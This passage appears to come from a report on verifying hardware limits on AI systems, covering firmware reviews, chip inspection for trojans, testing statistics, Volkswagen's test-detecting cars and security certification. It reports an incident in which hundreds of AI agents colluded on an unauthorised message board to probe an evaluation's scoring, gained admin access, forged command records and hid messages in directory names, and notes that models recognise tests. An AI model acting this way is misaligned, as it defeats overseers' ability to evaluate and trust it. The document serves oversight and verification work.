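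IOActive advertises that vendors can delay publication of a review or decide against it. If a chip has no public report, a regulator can't tell whether nobody reviewed it or the vendor disliked the findings. A regulator could avoid this by making vendors announce each review before it starts. Large customers also have some influence over vendors. Since October 2025, Microsoft has required companies to get a SAFE review at least once a year if they want it to sign certain start-up software for computers.

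A SAFE review also has no pass mark. Kondziela and colleagues explain that it assures readers only that a review following a standard approach took place. Yet ELE Times reported that a Nuvoton server-management chip had been "officially certified" when NCC Group reviewed it. A buyer could easily take this to mean that the chip had met a list of requirements.

OCP has since written such requirements. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* describes a companion framework, released in January 2026, that sets out what makers of each type of device should build. IOActive says SAFE reviewers now compare devices with OCP's product requirements, but they list any shortfalls in the private report.

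Little AI hardware has publicly been through the SAFE process. In 2023, Bryankel named AMD as one of the first companies to prototype publishing a short report, for its MI300X accelerators, and said that Caliptra had undergone security assessments. SAFE's standard review areas cover firmware security in general, so a vendor that wanted a reviewer to examine a compute cap would have to add it to the scope.

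Firmware updates also need review, because SAFE requires a review of every production version. Reviewers can examine only what has changed, which IOActive expects to reduce the work of reading code by 75–90%. At that rate, if the first review took 100 days, a guarantee processor updated every three months would need another 40 to 100 days of review a year. AI may reduce the work further. From 1 January 2027, OCP will require reviewers to supplement their own reading with AI-assisted review.

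### The Clipper chip and the scope of a review

An expert review can be correct and still give people too much confidence in a system. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the authorities recover the keys. The cipher was secret, so the government invited a few outside experts to examine it, and they reported favourably. In 1994 a researcher found a flaw in another part of the system.

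The flaw didn't contradict the experts' verdict, which was about the cipher. But buyers and officials needed to know whether the whole system worked, and they could easily mistake a favourable report on its most technical component for evidence that it did.

The same could happen with a built-in limit. A vendor might commission an excellent review of the circuit that counts operations but exclude the procedure for resetting the counter from the review. Readers should therefore compare a review's scope with each condition of the rule. For the hospital's card, a review of the firmware could cover only the first three of the rule's four conditions.

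### Why a sound design does not prove a sound chip

The factory, which usually belongs to another company, turns the layout into masks that work like stencils for printing the circuits. Somebody could alter the layout file on its way to the factory or after it arrives. Engineers call a malicious change to a chip's circuits a hardware trojan. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single employee with access to the files might be able to make such a change alone.

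Chips can also differ from their description without any sabotage. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, recalls dissolving the casings of memory cards after one batch failed. The cards were all labelled with the same brand and capacity but contained a wide variety of chips.

Attestation can't reveal differences between the design and the manufactured chip's circuits, because a chip can report the hash of its firmware but not the layout of its circuits. Someone has to inspect the circuits directly.

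### Comparing a chip with its layout

A scanning electron microscope can show individual transistors, but only on an exposed surface. Technicians have to grind or etch away the layers in the way, which destroys the chip.

Endres Puschner and colleagues tested how well this method finds hardware trojans. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes the study, which used chips from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre manufacturing generations. Smaller numbers mean newer processes and smaller features. The team took several thousand images of the chips' lowest layers. Software then aligned the images with the layout and compared each standard cell in turn. Standard cells are small ready-made circuits, such as a single logic gate, that designers take from the factory's library.

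The researchers couldn't plant changes in finished chips, so they altered the layouts instead. Comparing a chip with its layout works the same way whichever one has changed. The people searching did not know what had changed or where.

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, including all of those in the three older generations. The three they missed were all at 28 nanometres, where one speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells. The software also flagged about 500 unaltered cells out of more than 1.5 million, few enough for a person to check by eye. The team attributed the misses to image quality and expected cleaner rooms, specialised microscopes and better software to help.

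Dorschel and colleagues later used the same images to test whether image quality was to blame. They focused on the vertical connections between a chip's layers, which show up as bright dots. For each type of cell, they combined the dots from 50 examples so that dust and blur largely cancelled out. They then compared every pair of cell types that had the same width but different functions. A pair scored 1 if all the dots matched.

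Five pairs of cells scored 1 at 28 nanometres, as did one pair at 40 nanometres and one at 90. None did at 65, although the closest pair scored 0.97. Many of the look-alikes do opposite jobs. For example, one cell passes a signal on unchanged and the other reverses it. Sharper images of the same kind might therefore not reveal a swap. Dorschel and colleagues also showed in a simulated design that an attacker could use look-alike cells to defeat an open-source processor's access controls without visibly changing such images.

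Dorschel and colleagues' improved software detected all of the changes Puschner's team had planted, but that team had not deliberately chosen cells that look alike. On the five identical pairs at 28 nanometres, the software usually failed to detect a swap. A test with arbitrary changes measures how well inspection catches accidents and careless attackers. An attacker who had studied the cell library would be more likely to escape detection.

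Designers can address this weakness by telling their software to avoid look-alike cells, which anyone with the library can list in advance. Dorschel and colleagues expect this to have very little effect on the chip's size or speed. An outsider could require it as a condition of accepting the chip. Avoiding look-alikes wouldn't help against subtler changes to the chemical treatment of the silicon, which ordinary electron microscopy doesn't show. Some specialised imaging can reveal those changes, but using it on an entire chip would be difficult and expensive.

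### Looking through the back of the chip

Andrew Huang wanted a method that leaves the chip working, so that people could inspect the device they would use. Electron microscopy destroys its sample. Powerful X-rays can map a chip's transistors without harming it, but the equipment is the size of a building, and there are few such facilities. The owner would have to send the chip away and trust everyone who handled it on the way back.

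Huang instead shines an infrared lamp at the back of a chip on its circuit board and photographs the reflection from the metal just beyond the transistors. This works because silicon becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths of about 1,000 to 1,100 nanometres, and digital cameras can detect some of that light once the filter that blocks it is removed.

The images show the chip's large blocks, such as its memories and external connections, but not single gates. In Huang's sharpest image, each pixel covers about 1.13 microns, roughly the limit for this kind of light, while a logic gate in a 28-nanometre chip is about 0.8 microns tall.

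Infrared inspection alone would miss a swapped cell. Huang proposes combining it with a self-test, in which the chip computes a number that depends on its own circuits. A trojan could fake the right answer, but only with extra circuits. If designers make the test complicated enough, those circuits become large enough for the camera to detect. Huang's rough estimate is that a few extra bits in the calculation would be enough at 28 nanometres, and that newer processes would need more. He has not demonstrated the combination.

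The method also requires a reference image. With a closed design, an inspector can see the blocks but doesn't know which ones should be there, so Huang considers the method most effective for open designs.

### How far inspection reaches AI chips

Neither method could check a current AI accelerator completely. The H100 has 80 billion transistors in about 800 square millimetres, roughly 100 per square micron, so each of Huang's pixels would cover more than 100 of them. After removing the heat sink, an inspector could still confirm that the chip has the right number of large blocks and that its memories are about the right size.

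Electron microscopes can still resolve the transistors, but the number of false alarms becomes unmanageable. If a quarter of the H100's transistors are in standard cells, with four transistors in each, the chip has 5 billion cells. At Puschner's rate of one false alarm in 3,000, the software would wrongly flag about 1.7 million. A person who spent one minute on each and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 14 years to check a single chip. The rate might also be higher, because the H100's manufacturing process is several generations newer than 28 nanometres, the hardest of the four processes that Puschner's team tried.

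A guarantee processor on its own chip is much easier to inspect than an accelerator because it needs far fewer transistors and may not need the newest process. Its designers could choose an older process with few look-alike cells and leave those cells out. This favours a separate chip like the one in the retrofit proposal, but Petrie and Aarne note that an attacker can disconnect a separate component more easily than one inside the main chip. If the guarantee processor is part of the main chip, its signals are harder to tamper with, but its circuits are as small as the accelerator's and as hard to inspect. The same applies to Caliptra when a company builds it into an advanced processor. Outsiders can read the source code, but they would struggle to check the manufactured circuits.

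### How many chips to inspect

If inspection destroys a chip, the verifier can check only a sample. Suppose that a fraction f of a large batch has been altered and the verifier picks n chips at random. Each pick has a probability of 1 − f of being a sound chip, so the probability that all n are sound is (1 − f)ⁿ. The probability of finding at least one altered chip is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips are altered and the verifier inspects 300, the probability that at least one of the inspected chips is altered is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. The table shows how many chips the verifier would need to inspect for the same probability in other cases.

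| Share of chips altered | Chips to inspect |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The size of the sample should depend on how many altered chips an evader would need. If the limit is 10²⁵ operations and a run uses 10,000 chips, a developer would need about 1,000 altered chips to hide a tenth of the work, and inspecting 29 chips would probably expose one. The hospital has only one card, so destroying it for inspection would leave nothing to use, and inspecting other cards would not detect a change made only to this one.

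A change to the masks would be in every chip printed with them, so inspecting one chip would be enough. Larger samples are for detecting cases where the factory used two sets of masks or somebody swapped chips later.

These figures assume that the inspection detects every altered chip examined. If it detects only a fraction d of them, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − df)ⁿ. With d at one half, inspecting 300 chips gives a probability of 78% instead of 95%. If the alteration uses cells that look identical to the original ones, d is zero, and the verifier could inspect and destroy the whole batch without finding anything.

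If 1% or more of a batch had been altered, a verifier who inspected 300 chips would very probably have found an altered one. Finding none is easy to misread as meaning that the batch has a 95% chance of being sound.

### Who chooses the sample

The formula fails if the maker chooses the chips, because a dishonest maker would hand over 300 unaltered ones. The probability of finding an altered chip would then be zero, however many the verifier inspected. An operator who might have swapped chips shouldn't choose the sample either.

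The timing matters too. If the verifier announces the serial numbers before production, the factory can take special care with those chips. A safer order would be:

1. The maker or operator gives the verifier a list of every chip in the batch.
2. The verifier draws serial numbers at random.
3. Inspectors collect those chips immediately and keep them in sight until they reach the laboratory.

A maker might suspect the verifier of choosing particular chips for its own reasons. To address this, the two can jointly generate the random number that selects the chips. Each side picks a secret number and gives the other a hash of it. They then reveal both numbers and add them. Neither can change its number after seeing the other's, because the hash would no longer match, so neither can control which chips are selected.

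The sample can't include chips missing from the list, so the verifier also needs an independent count, perhaps from the factory's production records. Detailed images of a chip would reveal much of its confidential design, so the maker may insist that the laboratory work be done on its own premises. The verifier would then have to bring equipment it trusts.

### Keeping inspected chips unchanged

Inspection shows only what a chip was like on the day it was inspected. Huang describes this as a gap between the time of check and the time of use, during which somebody could swap the chip. A tamper-evident enclosure makes a swap easier to detect. After drawing their sample, inspectors could watch the remaining chips go into sealed enclosures and record each seal. If a seal is intact a year later, the chip inside is probably the one they saw sealed in.

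Sealing also makes later inspection harder. An infrared camera can't image a chip through a metal enclosure. If the enclosure disables the chip when opened, as Petrie and Aarne propose for the strictest limits, even an authorised inspector would destroy the chip by looking inside. Inspectors would have to do most of their work before sealing, and later sacrifice a few working devices to check that nothing had changed. Petrie and colleagues therefore want all the parties who rely on a guarantee processor to be satisfied with how its supply chain and the enclosure's are monitored. A separate guarantee processor needs this monitoring most, because it reaches the AI chip only after both have left their factories.

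## Testing whether the limit holds in use

Reviewers can approve the firmware of the hospital's network card, and inspectors can check its circuits against the layout, before anyone has tried to get a forbidden packet past it. To test the whole system, testers run the card, server, list and power supply together and try to send a forbidden packet through.

Parts that work correctly on their own can fail in combination. Suppose the card takes 30 seconds to load its rules and forwards all traffic until then, but the server starts in 20 seconds. For ten seconds after every restart, the agent can contact anyone, however good the address-checking code is. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that engineers who calculate a system's reliability from that of its parts typically assume that the parts interact as designed.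 The calculation therefore misses mistakes in the design.

### Two error rates

A limit can fail by allowing a forbidden action or by blocking a permitted one. Testers should report a rate for each:

- False-allow rate = forbidden actions allowed ÷ forbidden actions attempted
- False-block rate = permitted actions blocked ÷ permitted actions attempted

A limit can score well on a single measure and still be useless. If 99% of the connections in a test are ones the limit should allow, a card that blocks nothing is 99% accurate. The false-allow rate isn't enough on its own either, because it is zero for a card that blocks every connection, and the hospital couldn't use such a card.

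False blocks can also weaken the limit, because people loosen rules that get in their way. If the billing agent makes 20,000 permitted connections a day and the card blocks 0.1% of them, 20 fail every day. Somebody will probably end up adding a whole range of addresses to the list to stop the failures.

### A test plan for the approved-hosts limit

Testers could connect the hospital's server to a private network where some machines stand in for the insurer and the database and others act as unapproved hosts. They would put their own recorder on the cable beyond the card, because a card that wrongly lets a packet through may also fail to log it.

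| Test | What the testers do | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work | Replay a month of billing, including changes to the list | Permitted connections succeed |
| Adversarial testing | Take over the server and try name lookups, old lists and an impostor at the insurer's address | No forbidden packet reaches the recorder |
| Faults | Damage the stored list, overload the card and overheat it | The card blocks everything until it recovers |
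| Loss of power | Cut the power at random moments, including during a list update | The card restarts with the newest complete list and sends nothing before then |

The adversarial testers should have full control of the server, since an agent might gain it. They should also be able to read the card's design and source code, which saves them the time a real attacker could take to work out how the card works.

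The rule-writer should decide before the test whether a card blocks everything after a fault. A hospital can manage for an hour without billing, but a card that carried alarms from patient monitors would need a different rule.

Testers need to cut the power many times, because a fault may appear only if the power fails during the few milliseconds when the card is replacing its list.

The testers and the vendor should agree before the first trial what they will publish, so that nobody can drop a bad result afterwards. A useful report would include:

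- the hashes of the firmware and rules that the testers used
- the number of trials and failures in each part of the plan, with both error rates
- the time, money and access that the adversarial testers had
- every failure, including those the vendor has since fixed
- anything the plan left out, such as physical attacks on the card

Instructions for repeating a successful attack can wait until the vendor has repaired the fault, but the fact that an attack succeeded should not.

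### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose that the card has a probability p of failing in any one trial, and that the trials are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the next. As with the sampled chips, the probability that all n trials are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with n clean trials, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

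(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. If the true rate were one in a million or higher, the chance of seeing no failures in that many trials would be at most 5%.

Whether three million trials are practical depends on how long each one takes.

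| Kind of trial | Time for one | Time for three million, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted connection | 1 millisecond | 50 minutes |
| Power cut and restart | 1 minute | 5.7 years |
| Session with an AI agent trying to get out | 30 minutes | 171 years |

Testers can run trials in parallel, and with 1,000 servers the agent sessions would take about two months. The trials have to be a random sample of the situations that will arise when the card is in use, because sending the same packet three million times tests only one case. A sample that suits one hospital may not suit another.

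One failure among the n trials raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the vendor then repairs the fault, the tester can't delete the failure and keep the earlier clean trials, because the repair may have introduced a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in a repair except by running the repaired program for a long time without failure.

### Why testing can't establish very high reliability

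Some systems need failure rates far below one in a million. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

They ask what a period of perfect operation tells an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability. If the program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is:

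t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After running for 1,000 hours (about six weeks) without failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and about a 10% chance of lasting another year. It would have to run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to have an even chance of lasting a billion more.

Finding and repairing faults has diminishing returns, because the common faults tend to show up first. In one military-style command and control system, nearly 12 times as much testing made failures less than four times rarer. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

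Other evidence, such as the vendor's record, can give an observer some confidence before testing begins. But if ten earlier products all met their reliability targets and the observer knows nothing else, their formula still gives the eleventh a 1 in 12 chance (about 8%) of missing its target. Combining such a record with a long test without failures increases confidence, but not dramatically.

Moving a function into hardware does not solve the problem either. The failures that are hard to rule out are design faults, which come from complexity, and a complex circuit can have as many as a complex program. Littlewood and Strigini concede that building a function purely in hardware might force designers to keep it simple. This favours limits like the approved-hosts rule, which compares addresses and checks keys, over a watchdog that uses a trained model to judge whether an agent's behaviour looks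 suspicious.

### Why an attacker breaks the calculation

The 3/n bound holds only if the trials are independent and the failure rate stays constant. An attacker who adapts violates both conditions, because each failed attempt informs the next and a method that works once will probably work again.

Suppose the card has a back door that opens when it receives a particular 128-bit number. Three million random packets have practically no chance of containing that number, so the test would find no failures and the calculated bound on the failure rate would be one in a million. But whoever planted the back door would get through on the first attempt, and if they published the number, anyone else could do the same on every card with the same firmware.

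AI agents can adapt as a group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents shared findings on an unauthorised message board around the time of the Hugging Face attack. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that other agents could learn from. Counting their attempts as 1,200 independent trials would badly underestimate what they could do together.

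Adversarial testers should therefore report how much effort they made rather than convert it into a failure rate. A report that four specialists with the source code found no way past the limit in 60 days gives a regulator some idea of how much effort an attack would take, but not the probability that the next attack will fail.

### Cars that recognised the test

Even many honestly run trials can mislead if the product behaves differently during a test. About 590,000 diesel cars that Volkswagen sold in the United States did this, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

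The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) required laboratory tests in which a car on rollers followed a fixed pattern of speeds. Instruments measured its exhaust, including nitrogen oxides, a group of polluting gases. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, explains that the test conditions were standard and public so that an independent laboratory could repeat the test fairly. The main American cycle takes about 31 minutes and covers 11 miles. Because Volkswagen knew these details, its cars could recognise the cycle from measurements such as time and distance. When the pattern didn't match, the engine software cut back the emission controls, and the cars gave off up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

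Accounts differ on who wrote this software. The Justice Department says that Volkswagen's engineers designed and implemented it, and another company, IAV, agreed to plead guilty over its part in the work. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that the supplier Bosch created the test-detection code and that Volkswagen enabled it by choosing the settings. They relied partly on Bosch documents from car-tuning websites and couldn't be certain the documents were authentic. BloombergNEF reports that Bosch declined to comment on the study and had earlier called car owners' claims that its staff conspired with Volkswagen "wild and unfounded".

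The cheating came to light because researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-governmental organisation, had commissioned the work. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how they fitted three cars with portable instruments and drove them on five routes in California. Two of the cars also went through the official test cycle at CARB's laboratory.

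| Car | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory | Nitrogen oxides on the road |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | 0.016 g/km, less than half the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | No laboratory test | Within the limit, except about 10 times over it on a hilly rural route |

The team did not name the manufacturers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) links the two worst results to Volkswagen. Car B also made a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State and averaged six times the limit. It met the standard on flat stretches at a steady 120 kilometres an hour, so a road test confined to such stretches would have missed the excess emissions.

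Thompson and colleagues had found a discrepancy but not its cause, and they limited their conclusions to the three cars. Volkswagen then spent more than 18 months giving regulators test results and explanations that suggested innocent technical problems. In 2014 it issued a software update, presented as an improvement, that helped the cars detect tests from the angle of the steering wheel. It admitted the truth in September 2015.

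The government had written both the emissions limit and the test, but Volkswagen controlled how the car behaved during the test. Remote attestation would not have exposed the cheating, because the same software ran in the laboratory and on the road and its hash would have matched in both places. Reading the software could have exposed it. Contag and colleagues later built a tool that searched 926 versions of engine firmware for the test-detection code and found possible examples in 406.

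A dishonest vendor could program the hospital's card to enforce the list only when it detected the published test traffic or the laboratory's addresses. To guard against this, testers could buy cards from an ordinary shop, publish their method but keep the random choices secret until the tests are over, and repeat some trials in the working hospital with their own recorder.

AI models can often recognise tests too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to have recognised that it was being tested. An agent that recognises a test of the card might not seriously try to get past it. Testers should therefore also use people and scripted attacks, and should not treat an agent's good behaviour as evidence that the card works.

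### Investigating after an incident

When a limit fails in use, outsiders can investigate what happened. They have evidence from a real attack, which may have used methods no tester thought of. But an investigation starts only if somebody notices the failure, and it depends on which records survive and who controls access to them.

The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack is a recent example. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and published a joint report in August 2026.

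OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated.

For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they raised concerns about gaps, OpenAI supplied a much broader set. The extra data helped them correct at least one misunderstanding. They had taken a recurring name for a phase of a project, but it belonged to an agent that was organising much of the work.

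To check how complete the new set was, they then picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that had written each one. They estimated that their transcripts contained slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. An investigator of any limit could use the same method if two sets of records describe the same events.

With this access, METR could reconstruct how the agents cooperated and establish that about 700 took part in the attack, nearly all of them, perhaps all, from two models. Their actions seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation's scoring program worked, not at stealing the answers.

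The records were less reliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made a different command appear in place of the one it ran. The investigators found only small, obvious forgeries, but couldn't rule out better ones. OpenAI had also copied the message board after agents gained administrator access to the system that stored it. A record kept on separate hardware that the agents couldn't access would have been stronger evidence.

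Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the investigators couldn't read everything. They delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them.

The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its planned repairs, the extent of the security breach or how training had produced the behaviour. The report therefore can't show whether a similar attack would succeed today, or whether NVIDIA is right that its platform could have stopped this one. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants fuller inquiries, which could take weeks or months, to cover causes and countermeasures. OpenAI published its own account and hired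 the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its key findings, but METR did not see that account before publication or check its claims.

METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR could state at the top whether anything important had been removed without explanation, and it said that nothing had. METR stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

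A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the investigation's restrictive terms and asked for the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when investigating American air crashes. The commenter suggested that if companies won't grant this access, the law should require it after sufficiently serious incidents. This would fix the investigation's main weakness, which is that the company under investigation set the dates, supplied the records and could edit the result.

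The hospital and the insurer could settle such terms before the card goes into service. Their contract could require the hospital to keep the card, every version of the list and the recorder's data after a suspected breach. It could also require the hospital to let an investigator publish the findings and choose which records to examine. Testers could then add to their plan any methods the investigation uncovered. For example, OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through directory names in a software store they were allowed to use. Two agents in the hospital could try the same through its database, and the card would not block them because the database is an approved host.

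## How laboratories certify security hardware

A hospital can't commission a code review, dissect sample chips and run three million trials for every network card it buys, so it would normally look for a certificate from someone who has done comparable work. The main international standard for certifying the security of computer products is the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), which merged earlier European, Canadian and American criteria. Its recognition agreement had 31 members in March 2021, according to *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022). Seventeen issued certificates, and the other 14 only accepted them.

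A certificate means that an accredited laboratory examined one version of a product, in one configuration, against a stated list of requirements, and that a national body reviewed the laboratory's work (Patel 2026, *SoK*). The product may still have vulnerabilities, and the certificate doesn't cover any feature that the list leaves out.

### From application to certificate

In August 2025 Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, known as BSI, certified a trusted platform module (TPM) made by the chip company Infineon. A TPM is a root of trust on a separate chip, which PC makers mount on the main circuit board. The certification report from BSI (2025) describes who did what:

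1. Infineon applied for the certificate and wrote the security target. This document identifies the product, lists the threats and assumptions, and states which security functions the laboratory should examine.
2. Infineon supplied evidence, including a description of the design, instructions for users and the results of its own tests.
3. The laboratory, TÜV Informationstechnik, repeated a sample of Infineon's tests and added its own.
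4. TÜV looked for vulnerabilities and tried to exploit them. No attack succeeded at the "moderate" level, a rating that reflects how much skill, time and equipment an attacker needs.
5. TÜV sent BSI a detailed technical report, which is confidential.
6. BSI, which had monitored the evaluation, checked that the result was comparable with others. It then issued the certificate and published its own report and the security target.

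Infineon wrote the security claim, TÜV tested it, and BSI decided whether to certify the hardware. Vendors normally pay the laboratory. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) reports that certification takes months or even years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

Patel, who used to evaluate network products at an accredited American laboratory, describes the work in step 3. Evaluators unpack the product and follow the vendor's instructions to reach the configuration that the certificate will cover. Sometimes the instructions are wrong, and the evaluators have to reset the device and start again. They then spend much of their time attempting things that the product should refuse. For example, they might present a deliberately broken digital certificate and check that the device rejects it for the right reason.

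### Where the testing is thin

A refused connection is harder to prove than a successful one. If the hospital's card sends nothing to an unlisted host, the cause could be the rule or a loose cable. If the connection is encrypted, a recording may show that the device closed it but not why, so the evidence depends partly on the evaluator's notes.

Some faults are also difficult to cause from outside. For example, a card may be meant to block all traffic if its random-number generator fails, but the evaluators may have no way to make the generator fail. The vendor then gives them a special version of the firmware that simulates the failure, so the test shows how that version behaves rather than the firmware whose hash is 7c1e.

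Evaluators mostly test requirements one at a time, although faults can come from combinations. A card with 20 settings needs 20 tests if evaluators change each setting separately, but testing every pair of settings the same way would take another 190.

Cryptography complicates certification because vendors often buy it from other companies. A card's secret key is only as unpredictable as its source of random numbers, which may be a licensed circuit that the card's vendor can't document and the supplier refuses to document. Erasing a key can be just as hard to demonstrate. Flash memory spreads data over different physical cells to limit wear, so firmware can overwrite a key while an old copy survives elsewhere on the chip. Reliable erasure matters for those sealed enclosures described earlier that would protect a limit by erasing the device's keys when somebody breaks in.

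Penetration testing can be less thorough than the name suggests. In the American scheme, evaluators search public sources for known flaws that might affect the product and try to exploit them, as an attacker with limited time and standard equipment would. Patel describes a certified card PIN terminal that researchers defeated by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal wire.

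Patel's account doesn't show how common these problems are. It combines published documents with one evaluator's experience at one laboratory between 2019 and 2021.

### What an assurance level measures

The Common Criteria define seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means the vendor provided more evidence and the laboratory examined it more closely. A plus sign, as in EAL4+, means the evaluation included requirements beyond those for that level.

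The level measures how deeply the product was examined, not how safe it is. A card could reach EAL6 for checking signatures on new lists even if nobody examined whether it blocks packets. An EAL2 certificate for the whole approved-hosts rule would be more useful to the hospital.

An evaluation's assumptions matter as much as its assurance level. Janovsky and colleagues cite an analysis of a version of Windows that was certified at EAL4 on the assumption that its users were well managed and not hostile. They also point out that the highest levels require a formally verified specification but not a formally verified implementation. So even at these levels, a certificate doesn't imply the kind of proof about a chip's actual design described in the section on design review.

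Smartcards account for 32% of all certificates, according to *Chain of trust* (2024), and half of the active certificates are at EAL4 or above. The American scheme has stopped using EALs and evaluates every product in a category against the same protection profile, a reusable set of requirements.

Other countries may recognise a certificate only up to a lower level than the one it was issued at. Infineon's TPM, for example, has an EAL4+ certificate. A European agreement recognises it in full, but the worldwide agreement recognises it only up to EAL2, plus the requirements for fixing flaws.

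### The European scheme and FIPS 140-3

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) established EUCC, the EU's own version of the Common Criteria. EUCC keeps the security target and the laboratory evaluation but groups certificates into two levels, "substantial" and "high". National authorities issue the "high" certificates and, in justified cases, may also reserve the right to issue "substantial" ones, according to a BSI report under the new scheme.

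In some cases, a private company can issue EUCC certificates. One such company, atsec, announces a "substantial" certificate for Blancco File Eraser, a program that deletes files, at EAL2 with additions in *Our First EUCC Certificate*. National bodies accredit the certifiers and laboratories, according to European Accreditation, which describes the scheme as an option for suppliers who want to show proof of assurance. An amendment in December 2025 changed the rules for certifying whole series of products and for maintaining certificates after changes, according to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

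FIPS 140-3 is a narrower American standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that generates and stores keys and uses them to encrypt or sign data. It has four levels, and the higher ones require more protection against physical attack. A FIPS certificate would help the insurer trust the secret key in the hospital's card, but it wouldn't show that the card blocks unlisted hosts.

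Certification under both standards has failed to prevent serious flaws in how chips produce digital signatures. Janovsky and colleagues describe two chips, a TPM and a smartcard called Athena IDProtect, that held certificates under the Common Criteria and FIPS 140-2, the predecessor of FIPS 140-3. The time each chip took to sign leaked information about its secret key.

The smartcard's flaw came from a separately certified software library. The library offered both fast and secure functions, and its security target stated that the fast ones were unprotected against certain attacks. The card's makers had probably used the fast functions by mistake. A watchdog built from certified parts could fail in the same way.

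### A security target for the hospital's card

The four conditions of the approved-hosts rule can form the basis of a security target. Here is an outline of one for a card meant to restrain an agent that may have taken over the server.

| Part | Draft text |
|---|---|
| Product boundary | The whole card with firmware 7c1e, including its root of trust, list storage, maintenance port and instructions |
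| Threats | A program with full control of the server contacts an unlisted host, smuggles data out in a name lookup or reinstalls an old list. An impostor answers at an approved address. A restart or fault leaves the card open. |
| Assumptions | The server has no other route to a network. The list-owner keeps the signing key secret. Only trusted staff can reach the card. |
| Security functions | Accept only the newest signed list. Check each host's key. Drop all other packets, including lookups. Block everything during start-up and after a fault. Record each refusal and sign reports of the firmware and rules. |
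| Exclusions | Harm done through an approved host, a badly chosen list and laboratory attacks on the chip |

The standard's catalogue of requirements covers much of this. It includes classes for recording events, managing settings and protecting the product's own security functions, so a laboratory wouldn't have to invent every test.

The card can't enforce the rule's fourth condition, so that condition has become the first assumption. The certificate would therefore be valid for a server with a wireless adapter, even though the card wouldn't contain the agent. Patel says it may be reasonable to leave one function to the product's surroundings, but warns that leaving enough of them gives the laboratory little to evaluate. The hospital should name a person responsible for each assumption.

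Whether the third assumption holds depends on who might attack the card. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings for rules built into chips. A hospital that wants the limit for its own protection is close to the minimally adversarial setting. If the insurer suspects that the hospital might quietly loosen the limit, the hospital's staff no longer count as "trusted", and the security target has to list physical attacks as threats instead of excluding them. For a compute cap on a foreign laboratory, the security target would have to treat the owner as openly adversarial, and the card would need a different design.

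### A valid certificate for a narrow claim

Suppose a vendor's card lets name lookups through, and the vendor doesn't want to redesign it. The vendor could write a much shorter security target. In it, the product would be the part of the firmware that installs new lists, the only threat would be a forged list, and the only security function would be checking the list's signature. The security target would also assume that all software on the server is trustworthy.

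The security target includes the assumption that the agent behaves, so a laboratory could examine this function thoroughly and find nothing wrong without anyone testing whether an agent can get a packet past the card. The certificate would still be valid, and the vendor could advertise a "certified AI watchdog".

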